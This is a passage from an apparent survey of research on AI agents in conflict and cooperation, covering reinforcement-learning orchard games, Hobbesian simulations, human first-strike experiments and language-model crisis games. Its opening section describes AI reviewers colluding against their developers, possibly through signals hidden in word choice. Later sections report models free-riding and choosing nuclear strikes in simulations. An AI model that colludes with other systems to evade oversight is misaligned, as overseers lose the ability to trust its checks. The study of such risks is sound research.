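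Commitments are also dangerous when they rest on a mistake. Hammond and colleagues mention Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the country's leaders were incapacitated. It was meant to deter an attack, which it could do only because it was hard to override, but this would also have made a false alarm catastrophic. They suggest limiting the commitments that AI agents may make, keeping people involved where the stakes are high, and designing agents that can renegotiate when circumstances change. All of these measures make threats safer but promises less certain.

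### When the public wants agents to compete

Cooperation between agents can harm others. Two shops that both keep their prices high are cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, since either could gain by undercutting the other, and their customers pay more as a result. Hammond and colleagues call unwanted cooperation between AI systems collusion. They distinguish this failure from miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and from conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate.

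Collusion matters for safety because developers often want AI systems to check one another. Suppose two systems review each other's work, and each earns a reward for reporting the other's faults. If both prefer that neither reports than that both do, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and the developer is relying on them to defect by reporting each other. Levine warns that programs able to read each other could work against the people they serve by reaching agreements that those people could neither match nor detect.

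Repetition and reputation can support such agreements too. The condition δ ≥ 1/3 does not depend on whether cooperation benefits anyone outside the game, and an identifier that helps honest traders find one another also helps members of a cartel. Only the sovereign can treat the two cases differently, by punishing traders for cheating and reviewers for staying silent, but it has to detect the silence first.

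Duclaux and colleagues therefore treat the threshold as something for designers to control. Agents that should cooperate need enough information about each other to be above it, while agents that should police each other need to stay below it. To keep reviewers below the threshold, designers might choose them from unrelated model families and hide which system wrote the work. Hammond and colleagues also suggest rewording the messages between agents, which preserves the meaning but may remove a signal hidden in the choice of words.

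Neither precaution is certain to work, because agents may recognise each other by their style or expect a reviewer trained on similar data to behave as they would. Both papers also concede that this theory is far from current practice. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that mutual transparency had no practical applications yet, and the 2026 results concern programs of a few lines, not neural networks with billions of parameters.

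## Simulations of agents that learn or plan

In most of the theory so far, players know the payoffs and work out their best replies. A program in an unfamiliar environment may have no information about the payoffs or about what the other programs will do. To find out, it can use reinforcement learning, in which it acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more. It can also plan, by simulating possible futures and picking the action that does best on average. Researchers have built small artificial worlds to see whether agents of either kind end up in conflict.

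Simulations can show that a few assumptions are enough to produce a fight, and an experimenter can change one assumption at a time to see which ones matter. They can't show how often real systems meet those assumptions. Unlike payoff tables, simulations also capture the fact that fighting and cooperating are both skills, and one may be harder to learn than the other.

### Fighting over apples

In 2017 researchers at the AI company DeepMind began to study games in which agents have to learn how to cooperate or fight as well as whether to. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) called these games sequential social dilemmas in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. A social dilemma is a situation in which agents that each pursue their own interest can all end up worse off. It is sequential if it plays out over many steps.

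In the game Gathering, two players walk around a grid and earn 1 point for each apple they pick. A new apple appears in the same place after a fixed delay. Each player can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice disappears for a set time. Hitting the other player earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself for a while. Each player was a small neural network that estimated the value of every available action, much as a Q-learner's table does. Each network learned only from its own rewards and treated the other player as part of the environment.

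Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of players for 40 million steps under different conditions. Players fired often when apples grew back slowly and when a hit removed the rival for a long time. They fired less when apples were plentiful. If apples grew back faster than one player could pick them, that player gained nothing by removing the other.

Leibo and colleagues treated players from the harsh settings as defectors and players from the generous settings as cooperators, then matched them against each other to find out which simple game this resembled. Where the payoffs formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma, with both greed and fear above zero. Fear was above zero because two aggressive players take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, whereas a peaceful player that meets an aggressive one never does.

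Fear here is just a difference between two payoffs. The networks did not explicitly represent the other player's intentions, so we cannot tell whether an agent fired a given shot to get more apples or to defend itself against a shot it expected. The experiment is good evidence that scarcity is enough to make learners aggressive, but it provides little evidence about suspicion.

In Gathering, the players that gave more weight to the future were more aggressive, although patience supports cooperation in the theory of repeated games. The theory relies on a partner that will retaliate later, whereas a player in Gathering that stops to aim loses apples now and gains more afterwards, so a very impatient player wouldn't stop to aim.

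Larger networks also fought more in Gathering, but they cooperated more in Wolfpack, a second game in which two wolves chase one prey and both earn more if they are close together at the catch. Leibo and colleagues explain the difference by how hard each behaviour is to learn. In Gathering, a player can pick apples without paying attention to its rival, but has to track its rival to hit it. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is simpler than hunting together, which takes coordination. So greater ability made the learners better at the harder behaviour, whether that was fighting or cooperating. These networks were tiny by present standards, and whether the same holds for today's systems is an open question.

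### Emptying the orchard

The players in Gathering could not destroy the supply of apples, since each apple grew back on a timer. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes a game, which later researchers call Harvest, where an apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby. With more than four apples nearby, the chance is 10 per cent per step, or about 10 steps on average. With one or two nearby it takes about 100 steps, and with none the apple does not grow back until the game resets. The apples are much like the fish in the lake with ten boats, except that they can run out in one area and survive in another.

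A single agent learned to leave enough apples to keep the supply going, but twelve agents that learned side by side did not. At first they moved at random and collected a fair number of apples. As they got better at finding apples, they began to strip the orchard, and from about the 900th game the supply collapsed. At the worst point they emptied the orchard about halfway through a game and collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random, which left every agent worse off.

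After about 1,500 games the catch began to recover. The agents could fire a beam that removed whoever it hit for 25 of the 1,000 steps in a game. They had learned early on not to use it, but firing became worthwhile once apples were scarce, and they gradually came to fire even when apples were fairly plentiful. With several agents out of play at any time, the remaining ones picked more slowly than the apples grew back, and the total catch rose slightly above its original level. When Perolat and colleagues removed the beam, the agents often exhausted the orchard before the game ended. *Gossip Agents* (2026) therefore attributes the recovery in Harvest to the exclusion of competitors, not to voluntary restraint.

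So fighting, itself a failure, partly prevented another, the exhaustion of the orchard. Perolat and colleagues compared agents that fired with agents that did not and found that, late in training, an agent did better by firing however many others fired. The equilibrium was therefore for everyone to fire. But the total harvest was largest when seven players did not fire, so the group fought more than was necessary to preserve the orchard.

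Perolat and colleagues also gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. That agent settled in a small part of the map, drove others out and harvested it sustainably, while the other eleven emptied the rest. In other simulations, all the agents had beams and the maps had walled areas with a single entrance. The first agent to learn to guard an entrance took most of the apples for a long time. On one such map, where one area was more fertile, the others never caught up. Adding entrances made the results more equal.

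Real fishers also divide fishing grounds into territories, as Perolat and colleagues point out. But people can bargain, reach agreements and appeal to officials, and the fishers at Alanya drew lots. The simulated agents could do none of these things. The simulation can therefore show that force is one way to stop agents from exhausting a shared resource, but not that agents able to negotiate would need it.

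### The Civilization Game

Long's 2019 thesis compares Q-learners to the people Hobbes described and tests whether Hobbes's remedy works on these learners. Long devised the Civilization Game for this test. Four learners start in the corners of a four-by-four board and take turns moving one square. Each square an agent leaves becomes its territory. On its turn, an agent earns 1 point for every square it holds and 10 points if it enters another agent's territory. It loses 25 points if another agent has invaded its territory since its last turn.

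Suppose the agents divide the board equally and each moves about within its own four squares. Each then earns 4 points a turn. If they all invade one another every round and their holdings stay about the same, each earns 4 + 10 − 25 = −11. If only one agent invades, it earns 14. Invading adds 10 points whatever the others do, and the invaded agent loses 25, so over a single round this is a prisoner's dilemma. Over many rounds, retaliation could make peace worthwhile.

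Ordinary Q-learners did not reach that peace. In a first test, they did hardly better than agents that moved at random. Long then added three mechanisms, each representing part of Hobbes's account.

The first lets agents share what they learn. Whenever one agent updates its score for an action, the other three make the same update to their own tables, as if they had been in its place. An agent therefore learns what an invasion earned the invader, but not whether its neighbour plans to invade next. Long still presents the method as a cure for distrust, on the grounds that it makes each agent's intentions known to the rest.

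The second mechanism is a vote after every four turns. If at least three of the four agents choose to "defer", all four must stay where they are and farm until the next vote. The third is a sovereign that gives every agent a bonus when a vote succeeds, including any that voted against. If the vote fails, it takes 10 points from the agents that voted to defer, to represent the danger of disarming alone.

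Long ran the game for 250,000 steps, three times for each kind of learner. The modified learners learned to defer reliably, their scores rose and stayed high, and invasions fell to zero. The ordinary learners improved slowly, with a few brief spells of positive scores, and kept invading.

A successful vote forbids all movement, so no invasion can follow it, which makes the zero less impressive. The agents learned to vote for a rule that the game enforced perfectly, which is an achievement, but a smaller one than learning to respect each other's land. Hobbes's difficulty was how to create such an authority among people who distrust one another, and Long built it into the game from the start. Long's sovereign also never catches the wrong agent, misses an offence or takes anything for itself.

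The vote itself contains a small assurance problem. If we count only the sovereign's payments and assume that each of the other three agents independently votes to defer with the same probability, an agent gains by voting to defer only when that probability is high enough. The threshold is about 56 per cent with a bonus of 10 and about 48 per cent with a bonus of 15. Long gives the bonus as 10 when describing the rules and as 15 when describing the experiment, so it isn't clear how hard this problem was. One caption also swaps the payoffs for invasion, giving the invader 25 and the victim −10. With those figures, an invasion would raise the total score instead of lowering it.

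Long tested the three mechanisms only together, so we can't tell which of them produced the result, and suggests that later researchers test them separately. The ordinary learners could vote too, and Long added the sovereign's payments to their scores when a vote succeeded, but they did not learn from those payments. The experiment therefore compares agents that can learn from a sovereign's rewards with agents that can't, rather than life with and without a sovereign.

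Ordinary learners may also have failed because they had too little practice. Long estimates that the board has about 67 million possible states, so an agent could encounter at most 0.4 per cent of them in 250,000 steps. The sharing mechanism gives each agent four times as many updates. Deferring also helps, because it leaves the board almost unchanged and lets agents practise in the same few states repeatedly. Fear of neighbours and slow learning would both produce persistent invasion here, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

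Finally, Long used the trained agents to test whether the game is a stag hunt, as Moehler's reading of Hobbes would suggest. He matched modified learners, as cooperators, against ordinary learners, as defectors. About two-thirds of 15 trials gave the payoffs of a stag hunt. In the one trial for which he lists all the payoffs, two cooperators averaged 0.459 each and two defectors 0.455, a difference of less than 1 per cent. Payoffs that close can change order by chance, and they probably did, since the type of game varied from trial to trial. The trials are therefore weak evidence about which game Hobbes had in mind.

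### Whether independent learners now cooperate

Since then, many researchers have tried to get self-interested learners to cooperate without a vote or a sovereign. Cooperation can be an equilibrium in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but learners may not find it. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) notes that in several studies the learners frequently ended up defecting.

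Whether agents cooperate can depend on details unrelated to what they want. The same paper studies a population of selfish learners, each of which adjusts how it responds to its partner's moves. Differences in learning speed alone can determine whether they all end up defecting or settle into nearly ideal cooperation. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes a similar sensitivity in pairs of Q-learners, which cooperate a great deal at some combinations of learning speed and patience and not at all at others. Defection prevails when they ignore past experience or care little about the future. Here patience promotes cooperation, as the theory of repeated games predicts, although it made agents more aggressive in Gathering.

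*Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) models agents that can leave a partner and start again with a new one, which may let a cheat escape retaliation. In the stable patterns of play, partners defect on each other for the first few rounds before they cooperate. These early rounds discourage agents from starting again, much as a registration fee discourages a marketplace cheat from taking a new name. Whether a population reaches such a pattern depends on its starting mix of strategies. As the patterns get longer, the range of starting mixes that lead to constant defection shrinks towards zero.

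The most encouraging recent result comes from training against varied partners. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) used small neural networks with a memory of the whole game so far. Each network played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, in which a player scores 1 per round for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for defecting alone and −1 for cooperating alone. Half of its games were against another learner, and half were against simple non-learning programs that respond to the last round with fixed, randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. The network's input did not indicate which kind of partner it had.

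Networks that trained with a variety of partners, without a description of each one in advance, learned to cooperate with each other. This result held under two learning methods and in ten repetitions. Networks ended in mutual defection if they trained only against other learners, or if they met the same variety of partners but received a description of each one in advance.

Weis and colleagues explain this in three steps and test each one. First, a network that meets many unknown partners learns to work out during the game what its partner is like and to adapt. Second, this makes it vulnerable to extortion. When they froze such a network and trained a new one against it, the new one learned to steer it into cooperating on unequal terms. In one version the extorter averaged about 1.25 per round, more than mutual cooperation yields, and its partner got at most 0.5. Third, when they set two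 extorters against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperating, and both became more cooperative.

In the theory of readable programs, more information about a partner made cooperation easier because the programs already had a rule for cooperating with suitable partners and only needed to recognise them. Describing the partners has a different effect on a network, which can then keep one habit for the fixed programs and another for fellow learners. It has no need to adapt within a game, so other agents cannot put pressure on it, and its games against other learners end as they would have without the variety of partners.

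This is fairly strong evidence that ordinary training methods can produce cooperation between self-interested agents if their partners vary enough. However, with one of the two learning methods, pairs of extorters sometimes fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random starting point. The number of rounds was also fixed at 100, and an agent that learned to count them would have reason to defect at the end. Weis and colleagues expect the approach to carry over to large language models, which also adapt during a conversation and train on varied material, but they did not test this, and their networks were far smaller.

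The cooperation in these simulations also depends on pressure rather than trust. An agent cooperates because its partner can make defection unprofitable in later rounds. This pressure may fail against an agent that never adapts, because an adaptable partner would make the best of the terms that agent offered. An owner who knew this might deliberately deploy an agent that doesn't adapt.

Reciprocity is harder to use with more than two agents, because an agent can't always tell who defected and whom to punish. In an orchard with twelve pickers, for example, an agent that finds the apples gone may not know who took them. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) therefore restricts its method to two players, where the defector is always clear.

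Results from the larger games are less encouraging. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested frontier AI models in new versions of two orchard games. In one, apples grow only if somebody spends time cleaning a river. The models cleaned actively at first, but as they gained experience over successive trials, more and more of them left the work to others. One wrote in its notes that it could "rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting". *OpenSocialJax* suggests that the models may have overlooked the value of cleaning because each saw only its own apples. In the other game, which resembles Harvest, the models exhausted the orchard in every trial.

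A high score in a simulated game doesn't always mean that self-interested agents would cooperate. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) searches for programs that do well in Gathering and in a cleaning game when every player runs the same code. It notes that the cooperation it finds comes from optimising all the players together, and isn't an equilibrium among self-interested ones. Rival firms therefore could not rely on such a program.

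### Planning against a rival with unknown aims

None of these learning experiments isolates Hobbes's diffidence, because none varies only what an agent believes about another's intentions. In *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, Kuusela and Roy (2024) varied this belief in agents that plan. Their agents are two civilisations in space that can't communicate and can only estimate each other's strength.

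Each civilisation's technology improves over time, at a speed that the other doesn't know for certain. At each step, one of the two, chosen at random, may attack, hide signs of its technology or do nothing. An attack destroys a target that is weaker and within reach, and the target then starts again from nothing. A civilisation receives a penalty of 1 when it is destroyed. The experimenter sets the penalty for attacking, which mainly represents moral reluctance. Kuusela and Roy call a civilisation selfish if it receives no penalty for attacking.

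The civilisations reason at different levels. A level 0 civilisation acts at random. A level 1 civilisation plans carefully but assumes that its rival is at level 0. A level 2 civilisation assumes that its rival is at level 1, so it has to consider what the rival wants and believes. The rounds of reasoning in the conflict game are similar, but they start from dominators, who always strike, instead of from random play.

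In the main scenario, a stronger civilisation faces a weaker one that may overtake it. This is closer to preventive war than to fear of an immediate attack, though Kuusela and Roy call it pre-emptive. The table shows what the stronger side does.

| Cost of attacking | Stronger side at level 1 | Stronger side at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, for both | Always attacks if its rival might overtake it | Always attacks |
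| 0.1, for both | Attacks more often the likelier its rival is to overtake it | Never attacks |
| 0.1 for itself, and an even chance that it is nothing for its rival | Not tested | Attacks in up to 23% of cases |

When attacking carries no penalty, the stronger side attacks constantly because it loses nothing by removing a possible danger. In the second row, a level 1 civilisation expects its rival to act at random even after overtaking it, and a powerful neighbour that acts at random will eventually attack. A level 2 civilisation sees that its rival, once stronger, would have nothing to fear from it and would lose 0.1 by attacking for no benefit, so it has no future attack to prevent.

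Deeper reasoning alone therefore reduced attacks, in this setting to zero. The paper's title suggests the opposite. That claim depends on the third row, where each side knows its own reluctance to attack but thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the other has none. A selfish rival that became stronger might well attack. If we ignore delays and the option of striking later, giving up 0.1 to avoid losing 1 is worthwhile once the risk of destruction exceeds 10 per cent.

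The estimate of 23 per cent has a margin of error of almost 25 percentage points either way, so on its own it is compatible with a rate close to zero. But Kuusela and Roy repeated the calculation under four assumptions about what the stronger side thinks its rival believes. When the stronger side was most confident that its rival would overtake it, the four attack rates were 14, 19, 22 and 23 per cent. If those runs were independent and had similar margins of error, their average of about 20 per cent has a margin of roughly 12 points. The same planning method also produced no attacks when the civilisations knew each other's costs. The effect is therefore probably real, but its size is hard to judge, and some of the attacks may come from errors in the planning method, which relies on random sampling.

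Even if we accept the figure, Kuusela and Roy's results support only the claim that doubt about a rival's motives can bring back attacks that careful reasoning would otherwise prevent. That agrees with the conflict game, in which a small share of dominators can make everyone else more aggressive. Kuusela and Roy did not show that deeper reasoning makes the trap worse. For that, uncertainty about intentions would have to lead level 2 civilisations to attack more than level 1 civilisations do. They could not make that comparison, because a level 1 civilisation thinks its rival has no intentions to be uncertain about.

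The weaker side's behaviour is clearer evidence of the effect of doubt. When it knew that its rival was reluctant to attack, it hid in at most 8 per cent of cases. When it was unsure, it hid in 31 to 50 per cent, with margins of error of about 20 percentage points. Hiding is a burden even if no attack ever comes, as carrying weapons was for Hobbes's travellers on journeys that ended safely.

Kuusela and Roy suggest that their findings may explain why ceasefires are fragile. This suggestion goes well beyond their model, since the parties to a ceasefire can talk and retaliate, and usually have allies. They acknowledge that they assumed civilisations are rational, know where their rivals are and cannot send messages, and they would like to see the work extended to more than two civilisations.

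Software agents may also lose less from an attack than these civilisations would. If an operator can restore a damaged agent from a backup, the agent may lose 0.2 instead of 1, and by the same rough calculation it should strike first only when it thinks an attack is at least 50 per cent likely. Software agents can usually exchange messages too. Kuusela and Roy mention that even civilisations with no common language might be able to send a message as simple as "I am not a threat", although a selfish civilisation would have good reason to send it too.

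## Games of fear and trust played by people and by language models

Kuusela and Roy could set exactly what a simulated civilisation believed about its rival. An experimenter can't do that with a person, but can remove the other player's ability to attack. Anyone who still attacks must have a motive other than fear.

### A button that only one person can press

*Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) describes a game in which two strangers each start with 1,500 yen and may press a button within 60 seconds. If neither presses, both keep their money. The first to press pays 100 yen, and the other loses 1,000 yen and can no longer press.

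Pressing always costs money, so a player has reason to press out of fear but not out of greed. Suppose the other player intends to press with probability p and, if both want to press, each is equally likely to be first. Pressing then yields 1,400 − 450p on average and holding back yields 1,500 − 1,000p, so pressing is better when p is above about 18 per cent.

Almost half the participants pressed when both players could. When only one could, one person out of 26 did. With so few people, the true rate could be as high as 20 per cent, but that is still far below half. Spite would have been a reason to press in both versions, since the attacker ends up 900 yen ahead of the victim. Players who pressed out of fear also gave others good reason to fear them. If half of all players press, a player earns about 1,175 yen on average by pressing and only 1,000 by holding back.

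*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) describes these results and a second experiment, with 176 students at Hokkaido University in Japan. Each student started with 1,000 yen and could lose only 500, which raises the threshold for pressing from 18 to 33 per cent. In this experiment 19.3 per cent pressed, and at that rate the people who held back did slightly better. Thirty per cent of the men pressed, but only about 5 per cent of the women. All 176 students could attack, so only the first experiment separates fear from spite.

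The researchers also sorted the students by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. In *The Preemptive Strike Game*, a thesis on the same research, Simunovic had expected people to attack their own group less. In the second experiment they attacked both groups at exactly the same rate, so people didn't need to dislike or distrust a particular group to strike first.

### Rockets, secrecy and trade

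In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) used a similar game with many rounds. Both players accumulate earnings, and in any round either can "deactivate" the other, who loses everything earned so far, earns much less afterwards and can't retaliate. Abbink and de Haan compared four versions and found no sign that players attacked out of pure nastiness, though players strongly feared that others would. Mutual trust reduced hostility considerably. *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) reports that fear in this game led up to 80 per cent of participants to strike.

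Abbink, Dong and Huang then added weapons. They had 228 students play in pairs for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, a player earned between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars from a lottery and could buy a "rocket" for 1 dollar. A strike cost 1.50 dollars and succeeded only if the attacker had more rockets. If both players had the same number, a strike ruined them both. Victims lost all their past earnings and 90 per cent of their future ones. Nobody could make money by striking, so players who cared only about money, and knew that the other did too, would never buy a rocket.

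| Version | Pairs | Pairs with a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Players see each other's rockets | 29 | 45% |
| Players see only their own rockets | 29 | 10% |
| Rockets visible, one player starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 70% |
| Same head start, and the players can trade | 26 | 27% |

Secrecy prevented strikes without reducing the arms race. Each player spent about 7 dollars on rockets whether or not the other player could see them. When rockets were visible, 17 pairs became unequal at some point, and in 13 of these the stronger player struck, usually at once. When rockets were hidden, 16 pairs became unequal and none of them fought. This fits Baliga and Sjöström's example in which an inspection triggers an attack that uncertainty had prevented.

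In the version with trade, each pair of students could also share 7 dollars a round if they agreed on a split, and a strike ended the bargaining for good. The share of pairs with a strike fell from 70 to 27 per cent, which supports Salib and Goldstein's idea that valuable future trade discourages attack. But neither student could learn to earn the 7 dollars alone, so the experiment didn't test the main objection to Salib and Goldstein's proposal.

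Fear probably doesn't explain every strike. In the version with visible rockets, three of the 13 strikes look more like spite, because they came in the last round, when the stronger player had nothing left to protect.

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) also tested the theory of preventive war, using an experiment where one side grows stronger between two rounds of bargaining. There were fewer wars when the shift in power was smaller and when the rising side could commit itself to later terms. Communication and repeated play also made war less likely.

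### What talk does for people

Khan (2017) tested Baliga and Sjöström's conflict game in a doctoral thesis, *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*. Each of the 160 participants played once, for money, against an anonymous partner, and 40 people played each of the four versions. The choices were labelled only "X" (strike) and "Y" (wait). A lone striker gained 5 points and a lone victim lost 11, so a self-interested player should strike if the private cost of striking is no more than 5 + 6p, where p is the probability that the partner strikes. The cost was 3 for 10% of players and 5.1 for 40%. For the other half, it was 9 in one version and 8 in another.

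The first tenth of players should always strike. That raises the threshold to 5.6, so the next group should strike too. When half the players strike, the threshold rises to 8. Players with a cost of 9 can then wait, whereas Khan expected those with a cost of 8 to strike.

Without communication, 22 of 40 people chose to strike when the highest cost was 9, and 26 of 40 when it was 8. A difference that small could easily be chance. Khan suggests that people may not reason through enough steps for the spiral to reach everyone. A simpler explanation is that a player with a cost of 8 and a threshold of 8 does equally well by waiting, which makes the experiment a weak test of whether the spiral reaches everyone.

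Talk had a much larger effect. When partners could exchange free-form messages before choosing, only 3 of 40 people struck in each version. Baliga and Sjöström's theory doesn't explain this well. In their solution, fairly tough players identify themselves by saying "hawk". With Khan's payoffs, a player with a cost of 5.1 would lose about 3.1 points on average by doing so, but only 2.6 by posing as a dove and striking. Such a player would therefore not say "hawk", so the solution would not hold.

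More likely, most people kept their word. If only the most aggressive tenth of players strike, a player with a cost of 5.1 gains just half a point, worth 25 pence, by striking too. Even a mild dislike of deceiving someone would outweigh that. The result doesn't show whether people would stay honest if they could gain more by striking.

Khan also found that people who expected their partner to strike were more likely to strike. A theory of fear predicts this, though some people may just have assumed that others would do as they did. In separate experiments, Khan let a third party, like the extremist in Baliga and Sjöström's model, recommend an action. Aggression was higher after some of these recommendations, but no increase was statistically significant.

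### Standard games with realistic stories

Researchers have begun to give language models similar choices. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) draws its scenarios from about 1,600 entries in a catalogue of AI risks kept at MIT. A language model, GPT-5.1, picked out the entries that involve several actors, matched them to standard games, and wrote a story and a set of payoffs for each match. In one prisoner's dilemma, for example, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same decision. GPT-5.1 also graded the scenarios, and 1,535 of 1,816 passed. Two people classified a sample of 30 from the story alone and agreed on the game in 26 cases.

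Cobben and colleagues gave the scenarios to 15 models, each playing against itself. They counted how often a model chose the action best for both sides together. The table shows the average and the results for six of the models.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models | 47% | 57% | 77% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% | 87% |
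| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% | 87% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |

The stag hunt is the most relevant of these games to the Hobbesian trap, because its only reason to defect is fear. Gemini 3 Flash behaved much like one of Hobbes's moderates who trusts the neighbours. It usually cooperated when that was in its interest and seldom otherwise. GPT-5.2, by contrast, cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating means giving something up, than in the stag hunt, where it only means taking a risk.

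Self-interest can't explain that pattern, and neither can fear alone, since a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma also risks betrayal. The stories may explain it, because the uncooperative choice in a stag hunt is the safe one, and in a story about dangerous technology the safe choice may look like the responsible one.

Scores in chicken are high partly because the scoring often counts an outcome as best even if only one side yields. Self-play also inflates the models' scores somewhat. When different models played each other, scores fell by 6 points on average, and the most cooperative models accounted for most of the drop.

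When Cobben and colleagues then added numerical payoffs to the stories, the share of jointly best choices in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken fell by about 11 percentage points, averaged over 14 models. When they removed the stories from the prisoner's dilemma and left only the payoffs, models defected 91 per cent of the time on average. In simple coordination games, shuffling the order of the two options lowered the models' performance by about 10 points, so part of their apparent skill was a tendency to choose the first option.

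The researchers also changed the rules by adding text that described a new institution. At baseline, six models made the jointly best choice an average of 62 per cent of the time across all the games. A trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each side raised this by 31 points, the most of any change, while binding contracts raised it by only 3 points. In chicken, crashes rose from 6 per cent of games to 38 per cent with contracts and 26 per cent with friendly messages, because models that learned the other side would swerve often went straight, and both sides had the same information.

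### Models in simulated crises

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had two language-model agents play a game in which they repeatedly chose between "attack" and "do nothing". The game ended as soon as either attacked. Chupilkin ran 320 games with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model, 80 games in each of four versions.

| Version | Games that ended in war |
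|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Three agents | 81% |
| Two agents who know there are ten rounds | 100% |
| Two agents who can exchange public messages | 42.5% |

In the basic version, nearly all the wars began in the first round. Many of the models' private explanations cited the need to strike first. But Chupilkin's instructions ranked attacking a peaceful opponent as the best outcome, so a model had reason to attack whether or not it expected to be attacked. This ranking makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, and the experiment can't separate fear from greed.

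The higher rate of war with three agents is also weaker evidence of suspicion than it appears, because most of the increase probably comes from having one more agent that might attack. If two agents each attack independently with a probability of 41 per cent, war breaks out in 65 per cent of games. With a third agent that is equally likely to attack, the figure rises to 79 per cent. This estimate is rough because the four models differed a good deal in how readily they attacked.

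In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a much more elaborate simulation, in which models played the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of themselves, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Some scenarios were about fear of a first strike, and others about resources, alliances or the survival of a regime.

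No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under heavy pressure. At most, models reduced the level of violence. Threats led opponents to escalate more often than to comply. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did occur, and Payne describes one model as willing to strike first when it judged itself vulnerable.

Deadlines seem to have changed the models' behaviour a lot. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Payne found that it looked passive in open-ended crises but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it would otherwise lose by the deadline. Twelve games is a small sample, and the games also differed in opponent and scenario. With seven scenarios and 21 games, the simulation can't establish that fear of a first strike makes models more aggressive than a quarrel over resources does.

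One of Payne's examples comes close to Hobbes's diffidence. A model inferred from the mismatch between its rival's announcements and actions that the rival was either deliberately deceptive or had poor impulse control, and it chose to assume deception. The mismatch could also have been an accident, because Payne's simulation occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the affected model was told. An agent that treats every broken promise as deceit would misread such accidents, much as in Schelling's model of false alarms.

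### Fear, instruction or imitation

The most convincing evidence that people strike from fear is that they nearly stopped attacking when the other player couldn't attack them. None of these experiments with models makes that comparison. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) comes closest, with a game in which only one side has nuclear weapons and the other can't retaliate, so a launch can't come from fear of a nuclear attack. But the experiment varies only the language of the prompt and has no version in which both sides have nuclear weapons. A better test would be to run the button game on language models, with one working button and then with two.

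For now, instructions explain much of the models' behaviour. Chupilkin's agents were told that a lone attack was the best result, and many attacked. The mediator in *GT-HARMBENCH* improved results by telling each model what to do. Payne had the models play leaders of rival powers, one of whom had a reputation for taking risks. A model that plays such a role well may escalate because the role calls for it.

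Imitation is harder to rule out. Many textbooks explain that rational players defect in the prisoner's dilemma, so a model that recognises the bare payoffs may be repeating the standard answer. That would explain why defection was 91 per cent without a story and far lower with one. Payne finds support for the ideas of Schelling and Jervis in the models' behaviour, but the models were almost certainly trained on text that discusses those ideas, and may reproduce them without facing the pressures that Schelling and Jervis described. The models' written reasons don't settle the question either, because a model can produce a familiar argument for a choice that it made on other grounds.

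People respond to wording too, which is why Simunovic and colleagues avoided words like "attack" and "opponent" in their second experiment. With models, wording can also determine whether they make a choice at all. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* presents the decision as a move in a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about using nuclear weapons. A model's apparent willingness to consider a launch can therefore depend on the prompt.

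Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Cobben and colleagues had another model search the written reasoning of ten models for signs of such recognition, and found them in only 0.34 per cent of cases. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model may not write down everything that affects its answer.

Choosing an action in a story also differs from carrying it out. Khan's participants earned less if they chose badly, but nothing happened to a model or anyone else when it chose to launch. Models might be more careful with real weapons, or less careful in routine tasks that don't resemble a moral dilemma. Most of these games allow only two actions, whereas a software agent that suspects another program might take its file can usually make a copy, ask the other program what it is doing, or refer the matter to a person.

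## Controlled trials of language-model agents that share resources

Several researchers have had language-model agents share food, fish or forks over many rounds. Earlier choices affect later rounds, and the agents can often trade, talk or wait as well as fight. These trials are closer to the conditions in which software agents work than trials that offer a single choice between attacking and waiting. They also involve many more design decisions, which largely determine some of the published results.

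### Robbery and submission

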